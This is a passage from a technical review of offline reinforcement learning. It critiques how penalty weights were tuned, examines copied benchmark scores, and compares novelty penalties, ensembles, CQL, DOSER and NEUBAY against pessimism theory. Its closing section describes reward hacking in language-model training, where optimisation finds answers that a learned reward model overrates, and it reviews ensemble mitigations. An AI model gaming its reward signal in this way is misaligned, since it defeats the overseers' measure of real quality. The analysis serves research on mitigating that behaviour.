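Nikulin et al., Yang et al. and Jeong et al. all chose λ for each dataset by training several agents and comparing their scores in the simulator. This fits poorly with the premise of offline learning, that nobody can try actions out before deployment. For each locomotion dataset, testing eleven weights with ten runs per agent takes at least 110 runs of up to 1,000 steps each, about a tenth as much experience as the dataset contains. On AntMaze, testing nine pairs of weights with 100 attempts per agent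 takes at least 900 attempts. The agents do not train on this experience, but the choice of λ depends on it.

The delivery robot's owner would have to run the robot up the ramp with each candidate policy, and the least cautious candidates are the most likely to tip it over. Starting with the largest λ would reduce the danger, because a heavily penalised policy stays close to the recorded behaviour. The owner could instead estimate each policy's return from the log, but those estimates are unreliable for the same reason the critic is.

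In 2022, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov proposed expected online performance, a measure that accounts for how many policies are tested. It is the average best score among k policies drawn at random from a sweep. Suppose a sweep produces four policies with scores of 20, 60, 90 and 100. Testing one gives 67.5 on average, testing two and keeping the better one gives 90, and testing all four guarantees 100. Nikulin and colleagues found that SAC-RND needs at least five tested policies for satisfactory results in all domains.

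Yang and colleagues report the measure for distributional RND and for two methods without a novelty penalty, IQL and ReBRAC. ReBRAC penalises distance from the recorded actions.

| Tasks and method | 1 policy | 3 policies | 5 policies | 15 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| locomotion, distributional RND | 69.9 | 79.4 | 82.5 | 84.9 |
| locomotion, ReBRAC | 62.0 | 73.3 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| locomotion, IQL | 65.0 | 71.7 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
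| AntMaze, distributional RND | 69.3 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| AntMaze, ReBRAC | 67.9 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 80.4 |
| AntMaze, IQL | 29.8 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 54.3 |

With a single test on locomotion, distributional RND leads IQL by only 5 points, and its standard deviation is 30.1 compared with 9.1 for IQL. A user who cannot test several policies therefore takes a larger risk with the novelty penalty. The measure also depends on the range of weights searched. A narrow range around a known good value would make any method look easy to tune, so the rows are comparable only if the researchers searched equally widely for each method.

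The AntMaze figure of 84.5 for distributional RND is higher than the method's published average of 76.0. A likely reason is that the best of 15 noisy results is often high by chance.

### Scores from 2021 and 2023

Rezaeifar and colleagues' agent, TD3-CVAE, averaged 50.3 on 12 locomotion datasets, where CQL averaged 52.3, and 42.6 on the hand tasks, where CQL averaged 40.3. They ran their agent with ten seeds but took the CQL scores from the D4RL paper, which used three. They used one pair of weights for all the locomotion tasks, which is a stricter test than tuning for each dataset, but they chose that pair by its scores on the same tasks. The result is therefore not evidence that the weights would suit another robot.

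Later averages are not comparable with these. CQL's average on datasets with the same 12 names rises from 52.3 to 61.6 in the scores that Nikulin and colleagues list. A newer release of the data probably accounts for much of this 9-point rise, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

Nikulin and colleagues ran SAC-RND with four seeds on all 18 locomotion datasets and on AntMaze. The table also gives the average over the 15 locomotion datasets that are not full-replay, because the scores they report for IQL and RORL (an ensemble method with up to 20 critics) cover only those 15.

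| Method | 18 locomotion datasets | 15 locomotion datasets | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-RND | 85.2 | 82.3 | 76.6 |
| EDAC | 85.2 | 82.9 | – |
| RORL | – | 85.7 | 65.2 |
| MSG | – | – | 83.6 |
| CQL | 73.6 | 70.2 | 50.6 |
| IQL | – | 68.9 | 63.0 |

Nikulin and colleagues report average scores of 85.7 for RORL and 85.2 for their own method, SAC-RND, which they call only slightly behind. On the 15 datasets that both methods cover, the gap is 3.4 points instead of 0.5. SAC-RND remains tied with EDAC after this correction. EDAC's designers also adjusted settings to the task, including the number of critics.

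SAC-RND has a large lead over CQL, about 12 points, but the novelty penalty may not explain all of it. Nikulin and colleagues also normalise the activations after each layer of the critic, and they report that this greatly improves stability. Normalisation alone cannot explain the lead if their plain version of RND used the same critics, because that version scored below CQL.

On AntMaze, MSG scores 7 points higher than SAC-RND, and more than half of the gap comes from the medium-play dataset, where SAC-RND scored 65.5 with a standard deviation of 35.7. Nikulin and colleagues point out that, unlike SAC-RND, MSG and RORL need pretraining or supervision by imitation to reach their scores. They could not get SAC-N or EDAC to score above zero on AntMaze.

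### Copied baselines and the fall in SAC-RND's score

In the 2026 comparison by Jeong and colleagues, SAC-RND has lower averages than in its original paper. Every method in the comparison uses at most two critics.

| Method | Locomotion (18 datasets) | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier-feature RND | 87.8 | 76.6 |
| distributional RND | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| SAC-RND | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| ReBRAC | 81.4 | 76.9 |
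| CQL | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 72.9 | 58.4 |

Only the first row is new. Jeong and colleagues copied the others, and the SAC-RND figures passed through several papers. Yang and colleagues credit them to the 2023 paper that introduced ReBRAC. Tarasov, Kurenkov, Nikulin and Kolesnikov wrote that paper and also created SAC-RND, so a careless rerun by a rival does not explain the SAC-RND figures.

Yang and colleagues describe the copied scores as averages over ten seeds, but four of the 18 locomotion entries for SAC-RND exactly match the original four-seed results in both mean and standard deviation: halfcheetah-medium-expert (107.6 ± 2.8), hopper-medium-expert (109.8 ± 0.6), walker2d-medium (91.6 ± 2.8) and walker2d-medium-replay (88.7 ± 7.7). So at least part of the column seems to come from the original runs.

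A test with four seeds can miss failures that show up with ten. On hopper-random, the score was 31.3 ± 0.1 with four seeds and 19.6 ± 12.4 with ten. If half of all runs reach about 31 and the other half stall near 8, the average is about 19.7 and the standard deviation about 12. All four runs would then succeed one time in sixteen, and a search over eleven penalty weights gives several chances for this to happen.

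On AntMaze, the average fell by 15.6 points, with drops on all six datasets.

| Dataset | 2023, four seeds | Later figure, ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| umaze | 97.2 ± 1.2 | 97.0 ± 1.5 |
| umaze-diverse | 83.5 ± 7.7 | 66.0 ± 25.0 |
| medium-play | 65.5 ± 35.7 | 38.5 ± 29.4 |
| medium-diverse | 88.5 ± 9.2 | 74.7 ± 10.7 |
| large-play | 67.2 ± 6.1 | 43.9 ± 29.2 |
| large-diverse | 57.6 ± 22.7 | 45.7 ± 28.5 |

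The drop in the average is about 3.3 standard errors, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain all of it. Tuning could explain much of the rest. If all nine pairs of weights were equally good on medium-play and the tuning runs also counted towards the final four, the winning pair would look 13 to 23 points better than it is, depending on whether one, two or three of the four runs were used for tuning. Nikulin and colleagues say they tuned with fewer seeds than they used for the final scores, but they don't say whether the final runs were separate from the tuning runs.

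The later SAC-RND figures may also come from a different release of the data than the original ones. Nikulin and colleagues used version 1 of the AntMaze datasets, because version 0 contains recordings in which the robot jumps from one part of the maze to another. Yang and colleagues used version 2 for all their own D4RL experiments.

Other copied numbers have changed too. Yang and colleagues report an average of 67.5 for TD3+BC, an older method that adds an imitation term to the actor's objective. That is the average over 15 datasets, but the 18 scores they list for it average 70.9. They list 80.5 for MSG on AntMaze, while Nikulin and colleagues list 83.6, and both cite Ghasemipour and colleagues as the source. In the 2026 table, ReBRAC's score on walker2d-random is 21.5 ± 0.1, whereas Yang and colleagues give 18.1 ± 4.5. The newer figure matches SAC-RND's original score on that dataset,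 so it may be a copying error.

Jeong and colleagues say they evaluated all the RND variants under the same protocol, with ten seeds and 100 test runs per seed. That can't be true of all the copied columns, because Yang and colleagues used ten test runs per seed on locomotion. This affects the averages less than the difference in tuning does. The new method leads distributional RND by 1.9 points on locomotion, which is large compared with the variation between seeds, since each average has a standard error of less than 0.2. But the standard error doesn't account for the advantage of a wider search. Jeong and colleagues tuned a bandwidth as well as λ for each dataset, and a competing method might also have gained a point or two with an extra setting to tune.

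### A penalty on distance without a novelty signal

ReBRAC is a useful check on the novelty signal, because it applies a similar penalty without one. It subtracts the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded action a_D, both in the actor's objective and in the bootstrapped value:

b(s, a) = ‖a − a_D‖²

This needs no predictor and no random target, and its gradient always leads straight back to the recorded action.

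The distance penalty should do worse than RND when the log contains several different actions for the same situation. In the delivery log with 900 climbs at 0.2 metres per second and 100 at 0.5, the average squared distance is 0.081 for a policy that always climbs at 0.5 and 0.009 for one that always climbs at 0.2. With a well-trained RND predictor, the choice between the two speeds would depend on the rewards. In the pillar example, with equal numbers of recorded trips to the left (steering −1) and right (steering +1), the average squared distance is 2 for either recorded action but only 1 for steering 0, which leads into the pillar. RND may also fail to penalise steering 0, but it would not penalise it less than the recorded actions.

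If this reasoning is right, novelty penalties should help most on datasets that mix many behaviours. The next table shows the 2026 scores averaged over the three robots.

| Dataset | ReBRAC | SAC-RND | Distributional RND | Fourier-feature RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 19.7 | 22.0 | 28.3 | 27.6 |
| medium | 83.4 | 83.0 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| medium-replay | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 87.1 |
| medium-expert | 106.6 | 107.3 | 108.9 | 111.6 |
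| expert | 106.1 | 105.6 | 110.0 | 110.7 |
| full-replay | 97.1 | 98.0 | 99.7 | 101.9 |

The Fourier-feature version improves on ReBRAC most on medium-replay data (11.7 points) and random data (7.9 points), which is consistent with the argument. Its gain on full-replay data, which are also mixed, is only 4.7 points, about the same as on expert data. SAC-RND's average lead over ReBRAC is 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. Novelty penalties therefore have a clear advantage on locomotion only in the repaired versions, for which researchers tuned more settings.

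On AntMaze the novelty signal adds nothing measurable. ReBRAC scores 76.9, and the two repaired versions score 76.6 and 76.0.

On the simulated hand it does much worse. Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 12 Adroit datasets.

| Method | Average over 12 datasets | Average over the 8 non-expert datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 58.6 | 25.5 |
| IQL | 53.4 | 20.8 |
| plain imitation | 36.7 | 11.7 |
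| distributional RND | 23.5 | 10.6 |
| SAC-RND | 12.9 | 1.0 |

Both RND methods score below plain imitation. On expert data for moving a ball, imitation scores 101.3 and SAC-RND 3.4. Nearly all the recorded actions there are good, so an actor that the penalty kept close to them would do well. Either the predictor gives low error to bad actions or the actor cannot find the good ones, and the benchmark scores alone are not enough to tell which. TD3-CVAE's average of 42.6 on an earlier comparison of the hand tasks suggests that novelty penalties can work there if they measure error directly in action space.

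ReBRAC and the RND agents also differ in their base algorithms, so these comparisons do not isolate the penalty's effect. A cleaner test would use the same agent and replace only the novelty score with the squared distance, tuning λ over equally many values for each penalty. It could include a dataset where, as in the pillar example, a bad action lies between two good ones.

All the offline scores compared here come from D4RL, with recorded measurements as input and continuous actions. Nikulin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test images or discrete actions, and that their network design may not carry over. Jeong and colleagues test exploration on Atari games and a simulated robot arm, but they run offline tests only on D4RL and leave other kinds of input, including images, to future work.

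### Running time

Nikulin and colleagues timed a million training updates of each method on halfcheetah-medium, using one V100 GPU, batches of 256 transitions and networks of the same size.

| Method | Minutes per million updates |
|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 11.2 |
| SAC with 2 critics | 12.9 |
| SAC-RND | 19.6 |
| SAC with 10 critics | 20.5 |
| SAC with 20 critics | 29.7 |
| SAC with 100 critics | 97.3 |
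| SAC with 200 critics | 178.3 |
| SAC with 500 critics | 424.0 |

The RND networks add about half to the training time of ordinary SAC, which makes SAC-RND about as fast as an ensemble of ten critics. SAC-N needs only ten critics on halfcheetah, so the novelty penalty saves almost no time there. On hopper, it saves a lot of time compared with SAC-N, which uses 200 or 500 critics, and less compared with EDAC, which uses 50.

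Searching for λ adds to the training time. At these speeds, training eleven SAC-RND agents for three million updates each would take about 10.8 hours, while training one SAC-N agent with 500 critics would take 21.2 hours. An ensemble of ten critics would finish in about an hour. These times come from small networks, which a graphics processor can train in parallel. Nikulin and colleagues argue that ensembles become impractical as offline agents grow, because even ten critics with 80 million parameters each would take too much computation to train efficiently.

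## What caution under uncertainty guarantees and what it costs

Benchmark scores show how a penalty performed on particular datasets, but not when a penalty is guaranteed to help. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) prove that if the penalty is at least as large as the error in every value estimate, the learned policy can fall short of the best one only to the extent that the data poorly cover the states and actions the best policy visits.

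### Why the best-looking action misleads

Extrapolation error comes from missing actions, but a smaller version of the problem occurs even when every action has some data. Suppose a robot can choose among ten speeds that are all truly worth 0, the log contains one trial of each, and the measured rewards have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The speed with the highest measured reward looks worth 1.54 on average. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest one tends to pick a speed whose noise was positive. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, because the chosen policy and the errors depend on the same data.

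Their remedy, pessimistic value iteration, covers tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. It works backwards from the last step. At step h it estimates the value update (the reward plus the value of the next state) for every state-action pair, subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s, a), limits the result to the range of returns still possible, and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty has to satisfy one condition. With probability at least 1 − ξ, where ξ is a small number such as 0.05,

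|estimated update − true update| ≤ Γₕ(s, a) for all s, a and h at once

Under that condition, the loss compared with the best policy π* satisfies

loss ≤ 2 Σₕ E[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)], where the states and actions are those that π* itself would meet

If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error, no estimate exceeds the true update, so the policy never chooses an action because it is overvalued. Estimates along the path of the best policy, π*, may be too low by at most twice the penalty, because the error and the subtracted penalty can each lower them by up to that amount. Since the algorithm picks the action with the highest estimate, it does at least as well as π* would with those reductions along its path. The bound doesn't depend on the penalties for any other actions.

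The theorem requires only that the recorded rewards and next states come from the environment in which the policy will act. It holds even if the log omits some actions or the new policy does not resemble the behaviour policy.

### A count-based example

When states and actions form a finite table, Jin and colleagues use the penalty

Γ(s, a) = β / √(n + 1)

where n is the number of times the pair occurs in the data and β is a scale factor. This is the count-based exploration bonus with its sign reversed. Suppose the delivery robot's best route has three steps. The log contains 399 trips from the storeroom to the hall, 99 from the hall to the ramp, and 24 climbs at the best speed. The three penalties are 0.05β, 0.1β and 0.2β, so the loss is at most 2 × 0.35β = 0.7β. A thousand more slow climbs would not change this bound, while 75 more climbs at the best speed would lower it to 0.5β.

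The policy can therefore be much better than the behaviour that produced the data. Most trips in the log can be poor, as long as it also contains enough good ones.

The bound is less useful for choosing the penalty's strength. In the tabular case, the theorem sets β to c·d·H·√ln(2dHK/ξ), where d is the number of state-action pairs, K is the number of recorded runs and c is an unspecified constant. With d = 6, H = 3, K = 400, ξ = 0.05 and c = 1, β is about 64. The theorem then guarantees a loss of at most 45, but the total reward in this task cannot exceed 3.

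Part of the excess comes from assuming that outcomes vary as much as possible. A 2025 review, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, describes a penalty proportional to H/√n as overly pessimistic and prefers one based on the measured variance of outcomes. If H is 100 but the value after a given action has a standard deviation of only 5, the variance-based penalty is roughly twenty times smaller. RND cannot make this adjustment because its labels contain no information about outcomes.

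### A guarantee for the worst case

Jin and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there is some task and dataset on which its loss is at least a constant times the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Their upper bound on the method's loss matches this limit up to β. The method is therefore close to minimax optimal, meaning that its worst case is nearly as good as possible, though it may not be the best on average.

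In this example, one action is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and the noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 1. If each action has been tried n times, a penalty of 2.24/√n is at least as large as the error in both estimated values with a probability of 95 per cent. The table shows how often an algorithm picks the better action.

| Trials of the better action | Trials of the worse action | Without a penalty | With the penalty |
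|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 100 | 84% | 16% |

If the two situations are equally common, the penalty lowers the average success rate from 84 to 58 per cent. The penalty looks better when each loss is compared with the uncertainty about the better action, 1/√n. In the first row, the algorithm without a penalty loses 0.16 on average, although that uncertainty is only 0.1. It would still lose 0.16 with 10,000 trials of the better action, because one lucky trial of the bad action can lead the algorithm to choose it.

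Real tasks offer many poor actions, which strengthens the case for caution. A robot with six motors, for example, has far more than ten. If the first row had ten worthless actions with one trial each, the algorithm would choose correctly only 18 per cent of the time without a penalty, but almost 99 per cent of the time with one.

### Whether RND error and ensemble spread meet the condition

For smooth value functions, Jin and colleagues prove the condition for a penalty of the form

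Γ(x) = β √( k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + I]⁻¹ k(X, x) )

Here x is a state-action pair, X the recorded pairs, k a measure of similarity and K the matrix of similarities among the recorded pairs. I is the identity matrix, which appears unscaled because the regularisation constant is 1. The expression under the square root is a Bayesian posterior variance. This is encouraging for RND, because Zanger and colleagues showed that the error of a modified, infinitely wide RND network has the same distribution as draws from such a posterior. But practical RND differs from the formula in three ways.

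The formula uses a standard deviation, but the squared RND error behaves like a variance, so it falls faster near the data. With one recorded climb at 0.4 metres per second, the penalty weight needed to match the formula is about β far from the data, 12β at 0.45 metres per second and 280β at 0.41. It grows without limit as the action approaches the recorded one, so no fixed weight is large enough everywhere. Taking the square root of the error would reduce the mismatch, lowering the weights needed at 0.45 and 0.41 to about 3β and 14β.

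The rest of the mismatch arises because RND does not account for luck. For a pair recorded n times, with no similar pairs nearby, the formula gives β/√(n + 1), so a single recorded climb keeps a penalty of 0.71β. A fully trained RND predictor has no error on that pair, even if its reward was a fluke. Ordinary critic ensembles have the same weakness because their members differ only in their starting weights and learn from the same transitions, so they all fit the same lucky reward. Training each member on a different random resample of the log would make their predictions differ on flukes. Ignoring luck matters little for D4RL's simulated robots, whose physics is deterministic, but it would matter a great deal for medical records.

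Finally, the theorem assumes that value updates are smooth in the sense defined by k, and β has to grow with the size of those updates. Nobody knows beforehand whether this assumption holds. If the robot tips over abruptly above a certain speed, a smooth random target underestimates how much the outcome can change between two recorded speeds. The condition must also hold for all pairs at once, which a perturbation test on random actions cannot establish.

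The theory explains why subtracting uncertainty is sensible, but it doesn't prove that either signal estimates uncertainty correctly. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates have so far been proven correct only in very simple environments, typically finite or linear ones.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates no uncertainty. It changes the critic's training so that actions the policy favours get lower values and recorded actions get higher ones. In its simplest form, the critic minimises for each state

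α Σₐ [π(a|s) − μ(a|s)] Q(s, a) + ½ Σₐ μ(a|s) [Q(s, a) − y(s, a)]²

where μ is the behaviour policy, y the usual label and α the strength of the correction. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(s, a) to zero gives

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − α [π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1]

The correction depends on how much more often the new policy takes an action than the behaviour policy did. If the behaviour policy never takes the action, the formula can lower its value indefinitely, although in a neural network, fitting similar recorded actions limits how far the value falls.

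The log has 900 climbs at 0.2 metres per second (reward 0.4) and 100 at 0.5 (reward 1.0). For a policy that always climbs at the higher speed, CQL estimates a value of 1 − 9α for that speed and 0.4 + α for the lower one. Once α exceeds 0.06, CQL rates the slow climb higher, even though all 100 fast climbs succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues make a different criticism of CQL, that it penalises all unfamiliar actions uniformly, whether or not their values are in doubt.

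### Staying near the distribution or within the support

CQL keeps the policy near the data's distribution, including how often each action occurs. A looser rule keeps it within the data's support, the set of actions the behaviour policy takes at all. The table shows the penalty each rule gives a policy that always climbs at 0.5, along with the count-based penalty, taken as 1/√n for simplicity.

| Fast climbs in the log | CQL | Support rule | Count-based penalty |
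|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 9α | 0 | 0.1β |
| 100,000 of 1,000,000 | 9α | 0 | 0.003β |
| 1 of 1,000 | 999α | 0 | β |

CQL's correction depends on the proportions of actions in the dataset, so at a fixed α it does not shrink even with a thousand times more data. A penalty on the KL divergence from the behaviour policy also depends on these proportions. The support rule has the opposite weakness, since it accepts an action that succeeded once by luck as readily as one that succeeded 100,000 times. An uncertainty penalty lies between the two because it shrinks as evidence accumulates. A well-trained RND penalty behaves more like the support rule, because it is close to zero on everything the predictor has fitted.

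In continuous spaces, a method has to estimate the support from the data. SVR does this with a conditional autoencoder and applies a uniform penalty outside the estimated support. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores for nine locomotion datasets, on which SVR averages 91.4 and CQL 77.6. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the uniform penalty may explain only part of the gap.

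### What the penalty blocks

The proof of the loss bound works for any comparison policy, not just the best one. A pessimistic learner is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, but if the data cover only mediocre behaviour, the bound guarantees only mediocre performance. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the drawback that the policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

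Suppose the delivery robot could safely climb at 0.9 metres per second, but its log contains no speeds above 0.5. With the length-scale of 0.2 used earlier, the expected RND score is 0.98 at 0.9 metres per second and 1.00 at the dangerous speed of 2. The penalty is practically the same at both speeds, so lowering its weight enough to allow the safe one would also allow the dangerous one.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, isolate this drawback in a game with two slot-machine arms. The log contains only plays of the first arm, which pays out half the time. They trained an ensemble of reward models, which disagreed about ten times more on the unseen arm. With a strong enough penalty, the agent always plays the first arm, whatever the second one pays. An unpenalized agent that remembers its results can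 try the second arm during deployment and keep playing the better of the two.

A simple rule is to play the unseen arm ten times and then choose an arm for the remaining 90 rounds. If the unseen arm gives a reward 10 per cent of the time, this rule earns about 0.04 less per round than always avoiding that arm. If it gives a reward 90 per cent of the time, the rule earns about 0.4 more per round. The calculation assumes that a bad trial wastes only one round, which is not true for a robot that tips over on its first fast climb and cannot go back to the slower speed.

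### Drifting into unfamiliar states

A novelty penalty like SAC-RND's applies to the actor's actions in recorded states. In deployment, a robot may reach other states because its policy differs slightly from the recorded behaviour or because the environment pushes it off course. For example, each steering command might be close to a recorded one but move the robot a centimetre further towards the edge of a ramp. After thirty steps, the robot may be somewhere no recorded trip went, and training never applied the penalty to the actor's actions there.

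This is another difference between practice and the theorem, which subtracts a penalty in every state, recorded or not. Model-based methods partly close this gap by generating imagined states and either penalising unfamiliar ones or ending the run there. Without such a model, the robot could still use the frozen RND networks to compute b(s, a) as it drives and stop when the score is high, provided that stopping is safe and the predictor does not overgeneralise.

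### Penalising only harmful actions

DOSER, a method by Wang and colleagues, is designed to reduce both over-caution and drift. It trains two diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from corrupted samples. One learns which actions occur in each state, and the other which states occur. To test an action, DOSER adds noise to it, removes the noise in a single step and measures how far the result is from the original. The action counts as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds a chosen percentile of the distances for recorded actions. DOSER tests states the same way.

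An unfamiliar action does not automatically receive a penalty. A learned dynamics model predicts the next state, and DOSER treats the action as beneficial if

- the predicted state is familiar, and
- its value is at least that of the state predicted after the best familiar action, which DOSER picks from ten samples of the behaviour model.

Any unfamiliar action that isn't classed as beneficial counts as harmful. Training pulls the values of harmful actions towards the lowest possible return, Rₘᵢₙ/(1 − γ). It pulls the value of each beneficial action towards a scaling factor times the sum of the best familiar action's value and the difference between the two predicted states' values.

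DOSER averages 93.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, against 93.0 for the best earlier method in the comparison. On two pen-spinning datasets it averages 83.6 against 72.7, but with only four runs each and standard deviations of 14.7 and 8.9. The ablation averages below, taken from the published scores on the nine locomotion datasets, show how much the selective treatment contributes.

| Version | Average score |
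|---|---|
| uniform penalty on every unfamiliar action | 91.6 |
| penalty on harmful actions only | 92.1 |
| penalty on harmful actions and bonus for beneficial ones | 93.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the uniform penalty noticeably degrades performance, but their results suggest a milder effect. The full method gains 1.6 points on average over the uniform penalty, and penalising only harmful actions, without the bonus, scored lower than the uniform penalty on three of the nine datasets. Most of DOSER's performance seems to come from detecting unfamiliar actions well. On a small navigation task, its detector separated familiar from unfamiliar actions better than an ensemble, a dropout-based estimate or a conditional autoencoder, but the comparison did not include RND.

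The selective step also relies on a dynamics model to predict the results of actions it has no data on. A model trained on climbs at 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second may predict that a climb at 2 metres per second also ends safely at the top. The predicted state is familiar and as valuable as the one after a normal climb, so the method classes the action as beneficial. It then trains the action's value towards that of the best recorded climb, instead of towards −10, the target for harmful actions when the lowest reward is −1 and γ = 0.9. Wang and colleagues list the reliance on the dynamics model among the method's limitations.

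### Long imagined runs without a penalty

Ni and colleagues extend their slot-machine argument to robots with a method called NEUBAY, first released in December 2025. NEUBAY maximises the average return over many plausible environments, whereas a pessimistic method optimises for nearly the worst environment consistent with the data. NEUBAY represents the plausible environments with an ensemble of 100 dynamics models, and each imagined run uses one randomly drawn model from start to finish. The policy has a memory, so it can use its experience to identify the kind of environment it is in and adapt.

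Removing the penalty brings back the overestimation it suppressed. NEUBAY controls this with long imagined runs. The label for a run of H steps is the sum of the predicted rewards plus γᴴ times the critic's estimate for the last state. If that estimate is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the label is 95 too high after 5 steps, 53 after 64 and 8 after 256. But model errors can build up over a long run, so NEUBAY stops a run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. It also normalises the models' activations, which keeps their predictions from exploding.

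NEUBAY uses uncertainty to decide when to stop an imagined rollout, not to lower value estimates. With the stopping threshold set at the highest disagreement in the data, the average score over 12 locomotion datasets was 80.1. It fell to 69.6 at the 99.9th percentile, 45.1 at the 99th and 22.5 at the 90th, because lower thresholds end rollouts sooner and shorter rollouts rely more on the overestimated critic.

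NEUBAY set the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. Its group averages are below those of the best method with explicit caution.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best cautious model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets with narrower coverage) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| simulated hand (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
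| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The pattern within the groups fits the slot-machine example only partly. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. The models trained on those narrow datasets learn from little besides one style of behaviour, and averaging over an ensemble does not help much if its members do not represent what could go wrong.

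Ni and colleagues then added an uncertainty penalty to the imagined rewards and changed nothing else, which tests caution more cleanly than comparing different algorithms.

| Penalty weight | D4RL locomotion | AntMaze (4 datasets with non-zero scores) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 12.0 |

On locomotion, a light penalty makes no difference on average and a heavy one does harm, but effects on individual datasets can be large in both directions. On hopper-medium, the best penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, whereas heavy penalties made six of eight low-quality datasets significantly worse. The collapse on AntMaze does not show that caution fails there in general, because the best cautious model-based method scores more than twice NEUBAY's average.

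NEUBAY also needs tuning. Ni and colleagues chose two settings per dataset by testing policies in the simulator, as the designers of novelty penalties did. Ni and colleagues also advise putting the penalty back where safety is critical.

### The same failure in learned rewards

Caution against unfamiliar actions assumes that the recorded rewards are right. In language model training, the reward is usually a learned estimate. People compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. There is no next state, so errors cannot spread through bootstrapped targets, but the spurious correlation remains because training searches for answers with high scores and finds those that the reward model overrates.

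Suppose the true quality of answers and the reward model's error both have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent. The highest-scoring of ten answers then appears 2.2 above average, but only half of that is real quality. If unusual answers have larger errors than ordinary ones, stronger optimisation favours unusual answers, and true quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

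*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) extends the theory of pessimism to this setting. The penalty must cover the error in the learned reward as well as the error in the predicted next value, which makes a valid penalty harder to design. With a suitable penalty, the loss still shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded runs, the same rate as when the rewards are observable.

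Researchers used ensembles for reward models, as they had for critics. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and optimised either the lowest score or the mean score minus a penalty for disagreement. They measured true quality with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. When the system picked the highest-scoring of many answers, these cautious scores practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved quality by up to 70 per cent, even with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong. When they trained the language model with reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

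Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward model ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because their members shared some errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training, and both beat a single reward model. If half of each model's error variance is common to all members and half is individual, averaging five members reduces the variance from 1 to 0.6, and no number of members can reduce it below 0.5. Disagreement between members reflects only the individual half. The same limit applies to critics that extrapolate in the same direction.

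A novelty signal such as the RND error does not depend on disagreement between reward models, so it could in principle flag an unfamiliar answer that all of them overrate. But it would also penalise good new answers, and it would miss errors on familiar kinds of answer, such as a preference for length that is present in the human comparisons. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used novelty in its original role, as a bonus, because training on human preferences tends to make a language model's answers less varied. It reported more diverse answers with about the same agreement with human preferences. Combining this bonus with a penalty for the reward model's uncertainty would both encourage and discourage the same unfamiliar answers, unless the two signals measured different things.
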